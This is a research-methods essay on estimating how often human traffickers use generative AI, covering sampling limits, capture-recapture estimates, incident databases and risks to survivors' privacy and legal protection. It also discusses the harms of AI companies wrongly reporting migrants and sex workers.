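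In a hypothetical example, a researcher reads 300 case files and finds no AI use. If traffickers had used AI in 1% of all cases, and the files always recorded it, the chance of finding none would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. She can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A shortcut called the "rule of three" gives the same approximate upper limit by dividing three by the sample size when the sample contains no instances.

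Files do not always record AI use. If they record only a fifth of uses, AI use in 5% of cases would appear in only 1% of files. A researcher would then be as likely to find no mentions as if AI were used in 1% of cases and always recorded.

| Share of real uses that the files record | What 300 files without AI use can rule out |
|---|---|
| All | Rates above about 1% |
| Half | Rates above about 2% |
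| A fifth | Rates above about 5% |
| A twentieth | Rates above about 20% |

She would have to read about 1,500 files to get back to a limit of 1% if the files record only a fifth of uses. It may be less work to find out how many uses are missing from the files. She could pick 50 of the 300 cases at random and ask police to examine the phones they seized. If five phones held recruitment messages written with a chatbot, the true rate would be roughly 10%, and the absence of AI from the files would be evidence of poor recording. Either way, the result would apply only to convicted traffickers.

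### Checking job adverts in stages

Researchers studying adverts should do the easiest checks first and test for AI last. They could begin by collecting adverts from the online groups in which survivors say they were recruited. They would set aside those from employers they can verify, then compare the rest with names and phone numbers that survivors have reported. They would test for AI only in the adverts with a confirmed link to trafficking and, for comparison, in honest adverts for similar jobs. If AI wrote half the adverts in each group, traffickers would be using it no more than honest employers.

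The researcher should also recheck a random sample of the adverts she set aside. If she set aside 4,000 and 2 out of a sample of 100 match a survivor's account, about 80 of the 4,000 probably do. Without that check, she would, without knowing it, miss traffickers who copy the details of real companies.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Comparing two incomplete lists can give a rough idea of how many networks are on neither. In a second invented example, an AI company has a list of 40 trafficking networks that use generative AI, and a police agency has a list of 30. Six networks appear on both, so the company knew of a fifth of the agency's networks. If the company's 40 were also a fifth of all such networks, the total would be 200.

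| Networks on both lists | Calculation | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 × 30 ÷ 5 | 240 |
| 6 | 40 × 30 ÷ 6 | 200 |
| 7 | 40 × 30 ÷ 7 | about 170 |

The table shows how much the estimate depends on a single match. A bigger problem is that the method assumes the lists are independent. Shared leads can make the number of undetected networks look much smaller than it is. Suppose the company tipped off the police about three of the six shared networks, and the police would not have found them otherwise. The police's own list would then have 27 networks, with 3 also on the company's list, and the estimate would be 40 × 27 ÷ 3, or 360.

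This would be a serious problem with real lists. WhatsApp supplied the lead for OpenAI's Poipet investigation, so that network would appear on both companies' lists because of a single lead. Shared databases make the problem worse, since their purpose is to spread leads. If each organisation recorded the date and source of every lead before passing it on, they could keep sharing leads and still allow an estimate.

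The estimate can also be too high if nobody spots a match because the police know a network by its boss's name and the company knows it by a building. Neither list provides evidence about networks that had no chance of appearing on it. The company's list, for example, can't include networks that run an open-weight model offline.

Researchers call the version with several lists multiple systems estimation. With three or more lists, analysts can account for some of the dependence between them. The Rights Lab's *Modern slavery prevalence estimation in the UK* reviews this approach alongside surveys and other methods, and concludes that no single method can capture the whole problem. There are not yet two adequate lists for AI use, so any published estimate of hidden cases would be premature.

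### Incident databases

A public register can help researchers find cases but cannot show how common they are, because the number of entries depends heavily on what journalists investigate and volunteers submit. The AI Incident Database has three entries on trafficking victims, each based on one or two reports, and none covers the Poipet network.

Dates also need care, because some entries give the date a story was published rather than the date of the incident, and a chart of incidents by year would mix the two. The entry for Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, the Indian man whom traffickers held at Tai Chang, is dated 29 June 2026 because AP published its story that day. He was held earlier, on dates AP did not disclose.

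The AI Incident Database requires a report from outside the database for each entry, except for "variants", which its editors attach to similar incidents already listed. A shelter with an unpublished case of a new kind therefore has no obvious way to enter it. A specialist register could accept such cases if a reviewer saw the evidence in confidence and published only the tool, the stage and a grade for each link. The register should also mark entries that come from the same investigation, such as the KT and 007TG entries.

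### Privacy and the risk to survivors

Better evidence requires collecting more information about people who have good reason to avoid attention. A record that a 26-year-old from a small country used a chatbot in a named compound could identify him even without his name. IOM and UNODC advise storing data on victims separately from data on the crime and the perpetrators. IOM's public dataset contains artificial records that preserve the statistical patterns of the real ones. But the randomness that protects individuals also makes small counts less accurate, so a handful of AI cases could disappear from such a dataset. Rounded annual totals would be safer to publish and easier to read.

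Survivors should know in advance who will see their answers. Muraszkiewicz recommends covering data sharing in the consent form and assessing privacy risks before any data is shared. Survivors must also be able to skip the questions about software without losing help.

Asking about AI on Britain's trafficking referral form could harm victims. Adults can refuse to enter the referral system, and the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Refusal to Consent* describes survivors' growing wariness of it. It also cites a peak of 5,598 reports in 2024 under the separate "Duty to Notify", which covers potential adult victims who do not consent. Immigration bodies made more than half of all referrals in early 2026 and charities only 4%, so the question would often come from an immigration officer. Officials already reject many claims for lack of information, and they could treat "I don't know what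 the program was" as another gap in someone's account. A charity should instead ask the question later and keep the answer out of the decision on whether the person is a victim.

### Victims who incriminate themselves

A worker who admits to using ChatGPT on fraud targets may risk losing protection as a modern slavery victim, as well as prosecution. The Migration Observatory's *Migrants and modern slavery protection in the UK* explains that people in the UK's referral system can lose its protections if they have engaged in serious crime. In December 2025, the Home Office paused decisions to remove protections on public-order grounds, but only until further notice.

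ICAT wants countries to write the principle of non-punishment into law and to clear the records of victims already convicted. It also calls for a period of recovery before victims deal with the legal process. Until such guarantees exist, a charity can limit the danger to survivors by recording categories instead of details. An entry such as "chatbot, exploitation, victim under orders" is enough for a count and doesn't reveal whom the victim deceived. The evidence is weaker because nobody can later check the entry against the victim's messages, but the trade-off is worth it for research on how common AI use is. A survivor needs a lawyer before he decides whether to provide details for a prosecution of the traffickers.

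### Wrongly flagged migrants and sex workers

The proposal that AI companies report every suspected case could harm people who are not traffickers. A migrant may ask a chatbot to translate a letter about an expired visa, and a sex worker may use one to write her profile. Both requests resemble things traffickers do, and a report to the police could lead to deportation or arrest. The OSCE and the Bali Process Regional Support Office themselves warned that large-scale technological measures can harm vulnerable communities, and advised companies to design such measures with survivors.

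Companies make mistakes even when enforcing their own rules. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, about one in nine. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so this is not the error rate for all bans. A migrant may never learn that a company reported her, so she may not get the chance to contest a mistake as a banned user can.

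Reporting every suspicion could also overwhelm the police. Amazon's million false matches for child abuse images show that an automated system can quickly fill an official count with errors. A better rule would require a trained person to review each case and find several signs together, such as recruitment, debts and talk of confinement, before a company reports it. Companies should report individuals only when someone seems to be in danger, and otherwise describe the network.

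### What offenders could learn

Publishing how investigators find traffickers could help traffickers avoid them, which is a good reason to withhold the phrases, account patterns or technical clues that led to a ban. The case for withholding totals is weak, because a trafficker learns almost nothing useful from reading that a company found 15 networks making job adverts, especially if the figure appears once a year. Interview questions are even safer to publish, since a recruiter cannot easily change what his former captives remember.

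### Where to start

The case-file field would yield the most evidence for the money, provided that it includes the "checked" entry and staff fill it in for every case in a small sample. If files recorded nearly all AI use instead of a fifth of it, 300 files would be about as informative as 1,500 are now. The field would also help the other steps, because court samples and overlapping lists both depend on someone having recorded the AI use.

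Anthropic could break down its 193 reports in its next update. This would take even less work but would cover only suspected child cases on one company's service. Legal duties and researcher access could reveal more but will take longer to arrange.

Shelters that receive people from scam compounds are the best place to test the field first, because they see many survivors from the same sites, including some who had to recruit their replacements. Researchers would learn little from these survivors' answers about men who traffic their girlfriends or families that exploit maids. The sample of those cases has to come from police units that already examine suspects' phones.
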